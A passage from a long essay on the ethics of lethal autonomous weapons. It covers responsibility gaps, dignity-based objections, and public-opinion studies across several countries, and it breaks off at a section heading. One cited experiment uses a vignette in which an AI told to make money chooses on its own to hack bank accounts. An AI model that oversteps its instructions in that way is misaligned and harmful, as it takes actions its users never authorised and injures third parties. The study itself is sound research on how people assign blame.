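Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it, just as it is to leave a learner driver alone with the car. If the aircraft couldn't be relied on to respect a surrender, the people who sent it into battle were negligent, even if they didn't foresee its particular reasons for bombing the column.

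This is a good reply if the army knew, or should have known, about the risk. But if the aircraft had respected every surrender in thousands of realistic tests, it would be hard to call anyone negligent, and Simpson and Müller would need another argument.

Simpson and Müller draw an analogy with engineering. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood washes the bridge away, it may be nobody's fault, because making it strong enough would have been a poor use of money. A system's tolerance level, in their terms, is how reliable it morally needs to be. They argue that weapons should have one too, and that some wrongful deaths could then occur without anyone deserving blame.

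The tolerance level has to satisfy two conditions. An army that uses autonomous weapons must impose a lower risk of wrongful death on civilians in the enemy country than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible.

One objection is that the weapons protect one country's soldiers by putting the other country's civilians at risk. Simpson and Müller answer with some invented policies for a population of 20 million:

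| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy is unfair even though it saves more lives than the second, because it puts a million people in five times as much danger as they would face if nobody had done anything. The fourth helps some people more than others, but it makes everyone safer. Autonomous weapons that meet the two conditions are like the fourth policy, since they remove the risk to the soldiers and reduce the risk to the enemy's civilians.

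Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges comes close to assuming what they need to show. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but people disagree about whether anyone can set similar standards of reasonable care for AI. The comparison also fits a camera that fails to see a white flag better than an aircraft that recognises a surrender and attacks anyway. That difference might matter a great deal to the victims' families, although the army could be equally blameless in both cases.

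Still, Sparrow's position can have the uncomfortable consequence of favoring a system that wrongly kills more people. In the earlier invented example, a human-run system wrongly killed 100 people a year and a machine killed 80. If someone was to blame for each of the 100 deaths and nobody for the 80, Sparrow would have to prefer the human-run system. Human culprits also often escape punishment. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

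### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Holding someone responsible can mean asking for their reasons, criticising their character or punishing them. After the bombing, investigators could demand explanations from everyone who trained, tested and launched the aircraft, and engineers could correct the aircraft or withdraw it from service. This would give people much of what they want from holding someone responsible, even if nobody deserved prison. But Sparrow could reply that he was worried about exactly this kind of investigation, one that ends without a culprit.

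Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. This fits the way armies work. A minister approved the aircraft, a company trained it, a testing unit certified it and an officer launched it. If each ignored a small warning, each bears some of the blame. But if they all did their jobs properly, it isn't clear that anyone is to blame, no matter how many people were involved.

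The law has ways of dealing with harm done through others, which the philosopher John Danaher discusses in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Commanders, for example, can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes. Courts could adapt this rule to an officer who knows that the aircraft has bombed one surrendering column and launches it again. The first bombing is a harder case, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, which the aircraft lacks and the officer may have lacked too.

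Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing, such as a senior general, could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This deals with Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer, because the general has agreed to it. It would also give the general a strong motive to have the weapon properly tested. But someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it, just as you can pay a friend's speeding fine without having been the driver.

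### Four gaps with different remedies

Some of this disagreement arises because "responsible" means different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps. The examples and remedies below apply their analysis to the bombed column:

| Gap | What is missing | After the bombing | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care | Standards that make failures easier to foresee |
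| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions | The officer can't say why the aircraft attacked | Software that its users can understand |
| Public accountability | Officials who answer to the public | The army says the software is a trade secret | Access to contractors' records |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | The engineers thought only about accuracy | Training, and authority to stop a launch |

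Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability, but other responsibility gaps may be more common. A doctor who follows an AI's diagnosis but can't explain it to the patient leaves a gap in moral accountability, even if the diagnosis is correct. If a machine turned off a ventilator based on such a diagnosis, the family would also complain that no one could explain it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced responsibility gaps like these long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision. They also warn against relying on a single remedy. A law that makes the manufacturer pay compensation doesn't require anyone to tell the families why the soldiers died. Software that can explain its decisions doesn't help if nobody has a duty to pass the explanation on. They propose designing the whole system, including the people in it, for meaningful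 human control.

### The wish to punish

Compensation and an explanation might still leave people unsatisfied. Danaher argued in 2016 that there can be a retribution gap as well as a gap in legal liability. As Kneer and Christen (2023) reconstruct his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people who see an agent cause harm want to hold someone responsible and punish them. Sometimes a machine causes harm and nobody deserves blame, so people will look for someone to punish and find no fitting target.

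Danaher's main worry is scapegoating. A court might punish a careful officer to satisfy the public, or the public might blame the aircraft and overlook a careless manufacturer. A manufacturer could encourage people to blame the aircraft by talking about it as if it had a mind. People might also lose trust in the law if they too often want someone punished and no one is.

Kraaijeveld (2019) replies in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the wish to punish can't justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. He adds that people should take responsibility for the wish itself, much as they should for their unconscious biases. He seems right about justification, because wanting there to be a culprit isn't evidence that there is one. But governments still have to deal with the wish to punish.

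In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who decides may carry the guilt for years. Suppose two patients need the only ventilator. If a machine chooses between them, no doctor has to carry that guilt. The idea is humane, but it doesn't apply to the surrendering column, where the choice was whether to kill prisoners. Someone who makes that decision correctly needs no relief from guilt.

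### Whom people blame

Sparrow thought people would find it hard to take the idea of a morally responsible machine seriously. Kneer and Christen tested this by turning his example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story participants read, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For half the participants, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the other half it was an AI called EMEX2.

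People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than Woods, with a *d* ranging from 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. People also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods (*d* = 0.58 to 0.73). The average rating for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

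People held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, so Kneer and Christen's conclusion that people partly excuse the humans when an AI is involved is misleading about the general. But people still held the general less responsible than they held Woods, so some responsibility that would have fallen on a human fell on a machine.

Blame also depends on how much the machine decides for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people read about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. They rated the blame that the AI and its user deserved from 0 to 100:

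| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The first two rows fit the pattern in Sparrow's argument, since the user's share of the blame falls when the machine makes the choice. The third row is harder to understand, because the user had only been interacting with an AI that then decided to seek power, yet people blamed this user as much as one who had asked for money. People may be too ready to blame whoever is nearby, so a commander would have to fear being blamed unfairly.

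### Punishing something that can't suffer

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale that appears to run from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54), and doubted that punishing a machine would give it what it deserved or deter it. They also didn't want machines to own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay damages.

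Lima and colleagues' data don't give much support to the idea that by "punishing" a machine, people just mean fixing it. They suggest that reform may be a crucial part of the wish to punish, and participants did tend to think that machines could learn from their mistakes. But people who believed more strongly in reform were no keener on punishment than others (*r* = −0.02). People were keener if they thought punishment would deter the machine (*r* = 0.34) or give it what it deserved (*r* = 0.28).

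*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly and participants gave up some of their own reward to punish it by reducing its share. The participants later realised that money meant nothing to the program. Ungless and colleagues warn that legally punishing a developer could leave a "satisfaction gap" when victims want the AI itself to suffer, but they found very little research on what would satisfy victims.

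The seriousness of the harm may matter too. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed humans and companies more when the outcome was worse, but seemed to blame robots less. Perhaps people who will blame a robot for a minor accident want to blame a human when the harm is grave. If so, that wish would be strongest in cases like the bombed column.

Courts can't punish the machine, so they have to place the blame elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 199 American mock jurors to study how this might work. The jurors divided the fault for accidental harms, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI. Thirty-six percent of the jurors put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person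 and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

Some of the AI's share often went to the user or the victim instead of the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In some American states, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation, so shifting blame to victims could cost them a lot of money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule that would let victims recover all the damages they are due from anyone who deployed or used the AI without reasonable care.

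### Operators who feel less responsible

All of these people were judging somebody else. The operator's own sense of responsibility may matter more, because it can affect whether the harm happens. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with a more cautious one.

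The AI's advice influenced participants' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible when they had an AI, even a cautious one. This is worrying for human authorisation because the law could name the officer who approves each strike as the responsible person, yet the officer might still feel that the decision belonged partly to the machine.

The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of control indirectly. A common way to do this is to ask people how much time passed between an action and its result, because people who feel in control tend to think less time passed. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) used this method with people who gave painful shocks freely or under orders. By the indirect measure, the cadets' sense of control was stronger in the morally difficult cases, so they may have felt closely involved in these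 decisions while saying they were less responsible for the results.

A simulated battlefield has no real victims, and cadets have less experience than serving officers. But people also shift responsibility onto AI when much less is at stake. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) found that students who used ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. This tendency was weaker among students who had to reflect on their own part in the answer. An army could similarly require operators to record why they agree with the AI before they approve a strike, though nobody seems to have tested this with weapons.

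### What the complaint detects

If the public objects to machine killing because they see that no one is responsible, they should assign less responsibility overall when the pilot is an AI. Kneer and Christen found no such drop. People still assigned blame, some of it to a machine that can't deserve it. The public's objection is therefore poor evidence for the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes, although his argument doesn't depend on public opinion.

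Cases where nobody is to blame also seem to be rarer than Sparrow suggests. They require an aircraft so well tested that using it was reasonable, and a failure that nobody could have been expected to prevent. Nobody has shown that any autonomous weapon is that reliable around people who are trying to surrender, so a commander who sent one into battle today would deserve blame if it bombed the surrendering column. Waymo's cars have a better safety record, so they are closer to the point where a death could be nobody's fault.

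The wish to punish explains part of the complaint, especially the anger at the machine itself. But much of the complaint is reasonable if it means that nobody has settled who must investigate, explain and pay. Governments can write rules for this before anyone uses the weapon. They could require the army to keep records of the aircraft's decisions, give a named officer the power to refuse a launch, and compensate victims' families without making them prove negligence. If a well-tested aircraft still bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, the families would get an explanation and compensation, but there might be nobody to put on trial.

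## Does killing by machine wrong the person killed?

Suppose an autonomous drone finds an enemy soldier asleep in his tent and kills him. He is a lawful target, the blast hurts nobody else, and the officer who launched the drone is accountable for what it does. Objections about accuracy and responsibility gaps therefore don't apply. According to the dignity objection, the soldier has still been wronged, and would not have been if a human had chosen him as a target.

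### The dignity objection

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave an early version of the objection in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argues that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has first determined, "in each and every case", that the force is legitimate. He bases this partly on the law of war, which he thinks implicitly requires a person to deliberate before killing. In his view, an officer has no authority to kill without deliberating, and so can't delegate that authority to a machine. Kahn (2022) quotes his conclusion that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

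Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, raised the same worry in 2013. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he separates the question of whether machines can pick targets properly from whether they should. He understands dignity as entitling each person to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual. The soldier in the tent has lost his legal protection from attack, but he keeps this right, so somebody must consider whether killing him is necessary in the case at hand. The people who program or launch the drone can't do that, because they act before the situation exists. The drone applies a general rule to the soldier, which in Heyns's view makes him "an object that has to be destroyed".

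Heyns compares killing by machine to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think such a penalty violates the right to life because the legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria, and no judge considers whether the particular prisoner should die. The prisoner may be guilty, and a judge might have passed the same sentence. If the comparison holds, the way a decision to kill is made can wrong the victim even when the result would have been the same.

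Heyns also thinks people should be able to hope for mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler met a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down could have earned him a medal, but he escorted it to safety. A machine that used all the force the law allows would have shot the bomber down. But the story is mainly about lives that a human might spare, and human discretion also leads soldiers to kill people whom the law protects.

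### Artillery and cruise missiles

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* describes the now standard reply to the dignity objection, which is that artillery and cruise missiles don't recognise anyone's humanity either. A gunner may shell a camp from 20 kilometres away without knowing who is in it, and nobody there can beg for mercy. Heyns himself accepts that many targets in modern war have no real chance to do so.

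Defenders of the objection answer that a human still chooses the target of these weapons. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people the missile will kill, but the officer has decided to attack a particular base and can hesitate over the decision.

This answer depends on what counts as choosing a target. The gunner chooses a place, and whoever is there may die. An officer who sends a drone into a valley to attack enemy soldiers also chooses a place, and specifies what kind of person to kill. If the gunner's choice is enough to respect the soldier in the tent, it is hard to see why the officer's isn't. But an officer who releases the drone over a whole country for a month has decided almost nothing about the people it will kill. The counter-reply therefore supports limiting where and for how long a machine may search more than it supports banning all autonomous weapons.

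Heyns comes close to this position. Unlike Asaro, he doesn't require a human decision about each use of force. He thinks people may have meaningful human control even if they only write the program, as long as they have a real chance to override it. He imagines an enemy commander in a building full of civilians. The law might allow an army to bomb the building, but a machine could go in and kill only the commander. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control because a person has identified the commander and the machine acts soon afterwards in a confined space.

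Heyns would prohibit weapons without such control even if they saved lives. He points out that human rights law also forbids torture even when it would save lives. But refusing to torture someone spares that person something terrible, whereas the soldier in the tent dies whether a human or a machine selects him. The civilians whom a more accurate machine would have saved can also appeal to their dignity.

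### Killing for no reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) imagine a racist soldier who fights in a just war and shoots only lawful targets, but does so out of hatred. Something seems wrong with these killings, although a better soldier might have shot the same people. Purves and colleagues conclude that a person who decides to kill in war must do it for the right reasons. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. A machine has none of these, so it can't kill for the right reasons even if it makes the same choices as a good soldier. They regard this as a strong objection, but think that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

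*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives an example of the harm that following the argument might cause. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, an army that used the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than one that used the machine.

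Soldiers also kill out of fear, revenge or boredom, often lawfully. A machine can't act for right or wrong reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that such a machine is morally preferable even to troops who will probably act for the right reasons. That follows only if a bad motive counts much more against a killing than a good one counts in its favour. If 80% of soldiers' killings had good motives and 20% had bad ones, a bad motive would have to count more than four times as much as a good one for the machine to be preferable.

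One could also say that the commander's reasons are enough. The officer who launched the drone may have wanted to stop an invasion, and a soldier who fires on orders also carries out someone else's purposes. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) criticises autonomous weapons but agrees with Kevin Jon Heller, who defends them, that we should not think of them as people. If the drone is only a machine, asking for its reasons makes no more sense than asking for an artillery shell's.

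Purves and colleagues could answer that the officer had reasons for the attack but none for killing this soldier in particular, since the drone picked him. But the gunner had no such reason either. The argument distinguishes the drone from the shell only if the drone is enough of an agent to decide whom to kill yet cannot have reasons for its decision.

Even if the argument works, it may show a fault in the killer without showing that the victim was wronged. If the soldier in the tent had been lawfully shot by a man who hated him, the soldier's family might be disgusted, but it would still be odd to say that the soldier had a right to a killer with better motives.

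### What soldiers owe one another

In 2020 two of the same philosophers, with a new co-author, offered an argument that does identify a wrong to the victim. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, reason roughly as follows:

1. People have a right not to be killed. In war, the soldiers on each side give up part of this right to the soldiers on the other side, who do the same in return. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants.
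2. A soldier can give up this right only to someone who is able to have duties, because the permission to kill comes with duties of restraint.
3. Having duties requires an understanding of what a human life is worth. People get this from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die.
4. A machine has no such understanding, so soldiers can't have given it permission to kill them.
5. The enemy officer can't pass the permission on. An accountant who may look at a client's tax records may not send them to another firm.

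The soldier in the tent therefore has a complaint against the officer who launched the drone. He would have the same complaint if the officer had sent trained dogs or children to kill him. The argument also avoids the problem of bad motives, because it requires only that the killer be able to act for moral reasons, and a hateful soldier has that ability even though he fails to use it.

Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma raised as an objection. If the machine is crude, it is a mere tool and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can give it permission after all. They accept the first claim but reject the second, arguing that a machine could follow the rules better than people do just by making fewer mistakes of fact and timing. For example, it might be better at telling a camera from a gun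 without understanding why the difference matters.

Accepting the first half implies that a drone that recognises surrender is open to this objection, while a sentry gun that fires at anything that moves is not, because it is only a tool. Using the sentry gun may be wrong for other reasons, such as the danger to civilians, but it is strange that making a weapon more discriminating should create a new wrong to the soldiers it kills.

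The step about passing on permission is also open to doubt. The accountant could send the records to another firm if the client had agreed to it. Soldiers don't sign an agreement with the enemy, so Skerker and colleagues ask what mutually beneficial terms they can be "modelled" as accepting. They also say that a very accurate machine would give soldiers more assurance that nobody would unjustly kill them after they surrendered. Both sides might therefore accept terms that allow such machines. Soldiers would then be permitting enemy officers, who can have duties, to attack them with a machine, rather than giving a right to the machine itself.

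### Cars and ventilators

Heyns thinks driverless cars are very different from weapons, because weapons are designed to inflict harm and cars are designed to avoid it. This seems right when a car brakes as hard as it can and hits someone anyway, but it is less clear when the software chooses whom to hit. Heyns objects partly to deciding in advance, and in the abstract, that some category of people may be killed. He cites a 2006 court ruling, also relied on by the German ethics commission, that struck down a law letting the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. His objection would also apply to a program that sacrificed the old to save the young, even though nobody wanted any old person to die.

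The other two arguments hardly apply to cars. A human driver usually acts on reflex in the last half-second before a crash, so a car that acts for no reason isn't replacing a driver who acts for good reasons. Pedestrians also never gave human drivers permission to kill them, so the car doesn't lack any permission that a human driver would have.

Life support is closer to the weapon case, although the people who run the system needn't want the patient to die. The machine decides about one identified person, and there is time to think. A hospital can therefore easily meet Heyns's demand that someone "sign off" on a death, and it can't use an army's excuse that combat is too fast. Heyns mentions euthanasia as a decision that people might hand to machines next. He also doubts that anyone would accept a computer as a judge, even if lawyers couldn't tell its rulings from a human's.

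A patient's own instructions could affect whether killing by machine wrongs her. Suppose a woman writes that doctors should stop her ventilator if her chance of waking falls below 1%. She has made the decision herself, and a machine that calculates the chance and stops the ventilator is carrying it out. It is hard to say that anyone has treated her as an object. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that guesses what a patient would have wanted, because that patient never made the decision.

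### If machines came to have reasons or experiences

Purves and colleagues' second objection, in 2015, was that programmers have to give a machine explicit rules and nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. This objection is weaker now because most AI systems learn from examples instead, which *Should we stop killer robots?* pointed out at the time was possible. But a machine that has learned whom a good soldier would shoot doesn't necessarily have a reason to shoot anyone.

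If a machine came to have beliefs, desires and experiences, the right-reasons argument would no longer apply to it, at least if its reasons were good. Skerker and colleagues would also require the machine to care about its own life and understand that it could end. They don't find this credible, but they say explicitly that soldiers give up their right in favor of agents who understand morality, whether or not those agents are human. A machine that met the conditions would therefore qualify.

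It is unclear how an army would know whether a machine is a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues hold that a machine could behave exactly like a moral agent without being one, so no test of its behaviour would settle the question. The Gradient's essay on punishing robots argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones would need to understand and respond to human blame. That could give engineers practical reasons to build machines that increasingly appear to have duties, whether or not they do.

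The dignity objection is harder to classify, because Asaro and Heyns both require a human to make the decision to kill. Heyns says that machines "by their very nature" can never understand the importance of life. If that proved false, he would have to say whether the decision-maker must be human or need only have that understanding. A wounded soldier could plead with a conscious robot capable of mercy and reasonably hope that it would listen.

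### Do the philosophers and the public mean the same thing?

Purves and colleagues say that their objections support the widespread aversion to these weapons. Skerker and colleagues say that their objection identifies "at least one major driver" of it. Researchers can use surveys to test what drives the aversion, but not whether it is justified.

The "moral line" answer that two thirds of opponents chose in the Ipsos polls fits all three arguments equally well, because it says that machines should not be allowed to kill without saying why. More specific questions and experiments fit them less well:

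| Argument | What people should think if it drives their aversion | What studies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dignity | An autonomous drone violates the victim's dignity more than a piloted one | 71% saw no difference in dignity |
| Right reasons | A human who can't feel is about as bad as a machine | People rated an unfeeling colonel somewhat lower than a normal one, but well above a computer |
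| Duties between combatants | The problem is special to soldiers | People also objected to computers deciding on parole and surgery |

The second row is only a rough test, since an unfeeling colonel still has beliefs and can act for reasons. Carpenter found that military personnel opposed the weapons more than other Americans did, which gives the third argument some support. One of the argument's three authors has spent a career working with the US military and reports that service members overwhelmingly believe in the moral equality of combatants. But service members may also know more about how weapons fail, which could explain their opposition. Skerker and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which is that soldiers haven't given terrorists permission to kill them either, yet being killed by a terrorist seems to arouse a very different emotion from being hunted by a robot. One of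 the three also doesn't share the special aversion to robots.

A closer match would still be weak evidence that people have the intuition for the reasons given in any of these arguments, because the philosophers began with the aversion and looked for a principle to fit it, much as Haidt's volunteers reached a verdict and then looked for reasons. A more informative test would vary only the feature on which an argument depends. Researchers could describe the same drone, with the same error rate, to all participants, but tell half that an officer had picked out the individual soldier and half that the officer had picked only the valley. If people's objection is the one Heyns describes, it should mostly disappear in the first group. The life-support experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, because approval was lower even when an AI only advised the doctor.

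## Do intuitions about machine killing differ between countries?

Most of the experiments described so far studied Americans or Europeans, and the wider field has a similar bias. Of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries. An objection to machine killing that seems universal may therefore be common only in the places researchers have studied.

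### Nine countries and six military uses

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues is one of the exceptions. Its respondents, 1,000 in each country, rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Half of the uses involve lethal force, and within each half the AI takes over more of the decision from one use to the next. These are the averages in four of the countries:

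| What the AI does | UK | US | Germany | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Non-lethal:* finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| *Non-lethal:* recommends evacuation routes during combat | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| *Non-lethal:* controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| *Lethal:* identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
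| *Lethal:* suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| *Lethal:* destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

The last use was the least popular in every country. Removing human involvement also lowered ratings more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

Being the least popular of six uses doesn't make it unpopular, though. Only in the UK did the average fall below the midpoint. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and the British average is below 4 but not below 3.5.) This is surprising, because the same survey asked whether machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, and people in every country agreed, most of them strongly:

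| Country | Autonomous lethal system is appropriate | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Taken literally, the average Spaniard holds two contradictory views, that machines should never do this and that it is fairly appropriate for them to do it. The wording may partly explain the contradiction, because the survey described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which could mean incoming drones or empty vehicles. It is also easy to agree with a principle when agreeing has no consequences.

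Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had some influence, mainly on ratings of the autonomous lethal system. It was linked about eight times as strongly to those ratings as to support for the six uses as a whole. Even for the autonomous lethal system, a person's view of AI's benefits to society predicted the rating about four times as well as principled opposition did. So someone who opposes killer robots on principle may not object to software that picks targets for a human to approve, and campaigners can't assume that opposition to one will carry over to the other.

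### How much depends on the country?

Only about 5% of the variation in overall support lies between countries. The researchers calculated this figure by dividing the variation into two parts:

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Here the variance is 0.079 between countries and about 1.57 within them, so differences between countries account for about 4.8% of the total. If the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the overall support of two people picked at random from the same country will differ by about 1.41 points on average, compared with about 1.45 for two people from different countries. The published averages for the autonomous lethal system also give a share of roughly 5%, so the low figure isn't just a result of combining killing and satellite photographs in one measure.

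About half of the variation between countries disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's age, sex, education and general attitudes, such as how useful they think AI is and how willing they are to use military force. People in China and Taiwan were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of its military use. The two have very different political systems, and each has reason to see the other's army as a threat, so neither democracy nor taking a particular side seems to explain their support.

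Some attitudes were more closely linked to support for military AI in some countries than in others. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive, while in the US and the UK, the same was true of people who trusted the United States.

The ranking of countries is less reliable than the ranking of uses, because a person in Madrid may choose a 5 where a person in Helsinki with the same opinion chooses a 4. Researchers can test for this by checking whether people with the same overall attitude answer each question alike wherever they live. The survey passed this test only approximately, and only when the researchers treated lethal and non-lethal uses separately. The researchers therefore describe the national averages as approximate.

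Many people also gave no rating. The share who said they couldn't assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to leave all six unrated. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents didn't rate the autonomous lethal system. If they had rated it 3.1 on average, the French average would have fallen below the midpoint of 4. In Germany, an average of 3.5 among those who didn't rate it would have been enough. The finding that only the British average was below the midpoint could easily be wrong.

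Britons were also the most wary of driverless cars in YouGov's eight-country poll, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, with 73% uneasy about them. Perhaps the British dislike handing control to machines in general, although they weren't unusually pessimistic about AI's benefits in the nine-country survey.

### Do people change their minds for the same reasons?

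Two countries can start with different levels of support and still respond to the same considerations. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in *Mind over Metal* with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the stated risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier American experiments had often used terrorists as the enemy, and critics could say that people will accept almost any weapon against terrorists.

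As noted earlier, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Peace Research Center Prague also reports that who the enemy was made no significant difference and that Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others. So the American finding that many people accept an autonomous weapon if it makes fewer mistakes probably isn't limited to Americans or to wars against terrorists.

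The higher Chinese support fits the nine-country survey, but an older Ipsos poll, from 2018, is less clear. In that poll, China had more supporters than the United States (32% vs. 24%) and also more opponents (60% vs. 52%), because fewer Chinese respondents were unsure. Among people with an opinion, support was almost the same in both countries. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise their army in a survey, but that wouldn't explain the similar ratings in Taiwan.

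### Evidence from Japan

Neither of the recent studies included Japan, but other researchers have surveyed people there. Kanazawa University (2022) describes a survey of 1,029 people in September 2020. Respondents read about four uses of AI (art, customer service, crime prediction and weapons). For each use, an imaginary researcher explained the advantages and worries and asked whether to continue the work. Respondents then rated how serious the ethical problems were under eight headings, such as accountability, safety and human control. Weapons raised serious concerns under every heading except privacy. Older people were more negative about all four uses. *Measuring trust in AI* (University of Tokyo, 2022) reports that weapons met far more scepticism than the other three uses.

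An experiment in Japan seems to contradict this. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people to imagine leading Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B. Sending soldiers would cause 210 casualties: 10 of their own soldiers, 100 enemy soldiers and 100 enemy civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause 100 casualties, all from Country B. Participants tended to choose the autonomous weapons, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

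In the scenario, autonomous weapons halve casualties and spare all of Country A's soldiers, so a person could find the weapons very troubling and still choose them. More unexpectedly, people were no keener on remote-controlled weapons than on autonomous ones, whereas most Americans preferred a human pilot when the risks were equal. But the Japanese participants compared each weapon with sending soldiers, not with the other weapon. They did so in separate questions with similar casualty figures, and may have just repeated their answer. Arai and Matsumoto also kept only 445 of their 1,200 responses after checking whether people had understood the scenario and taken the survey seriously. The people they kept probably paid more attention than the average Japanese adult would.

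### Three groups of countries in the Moral Machine

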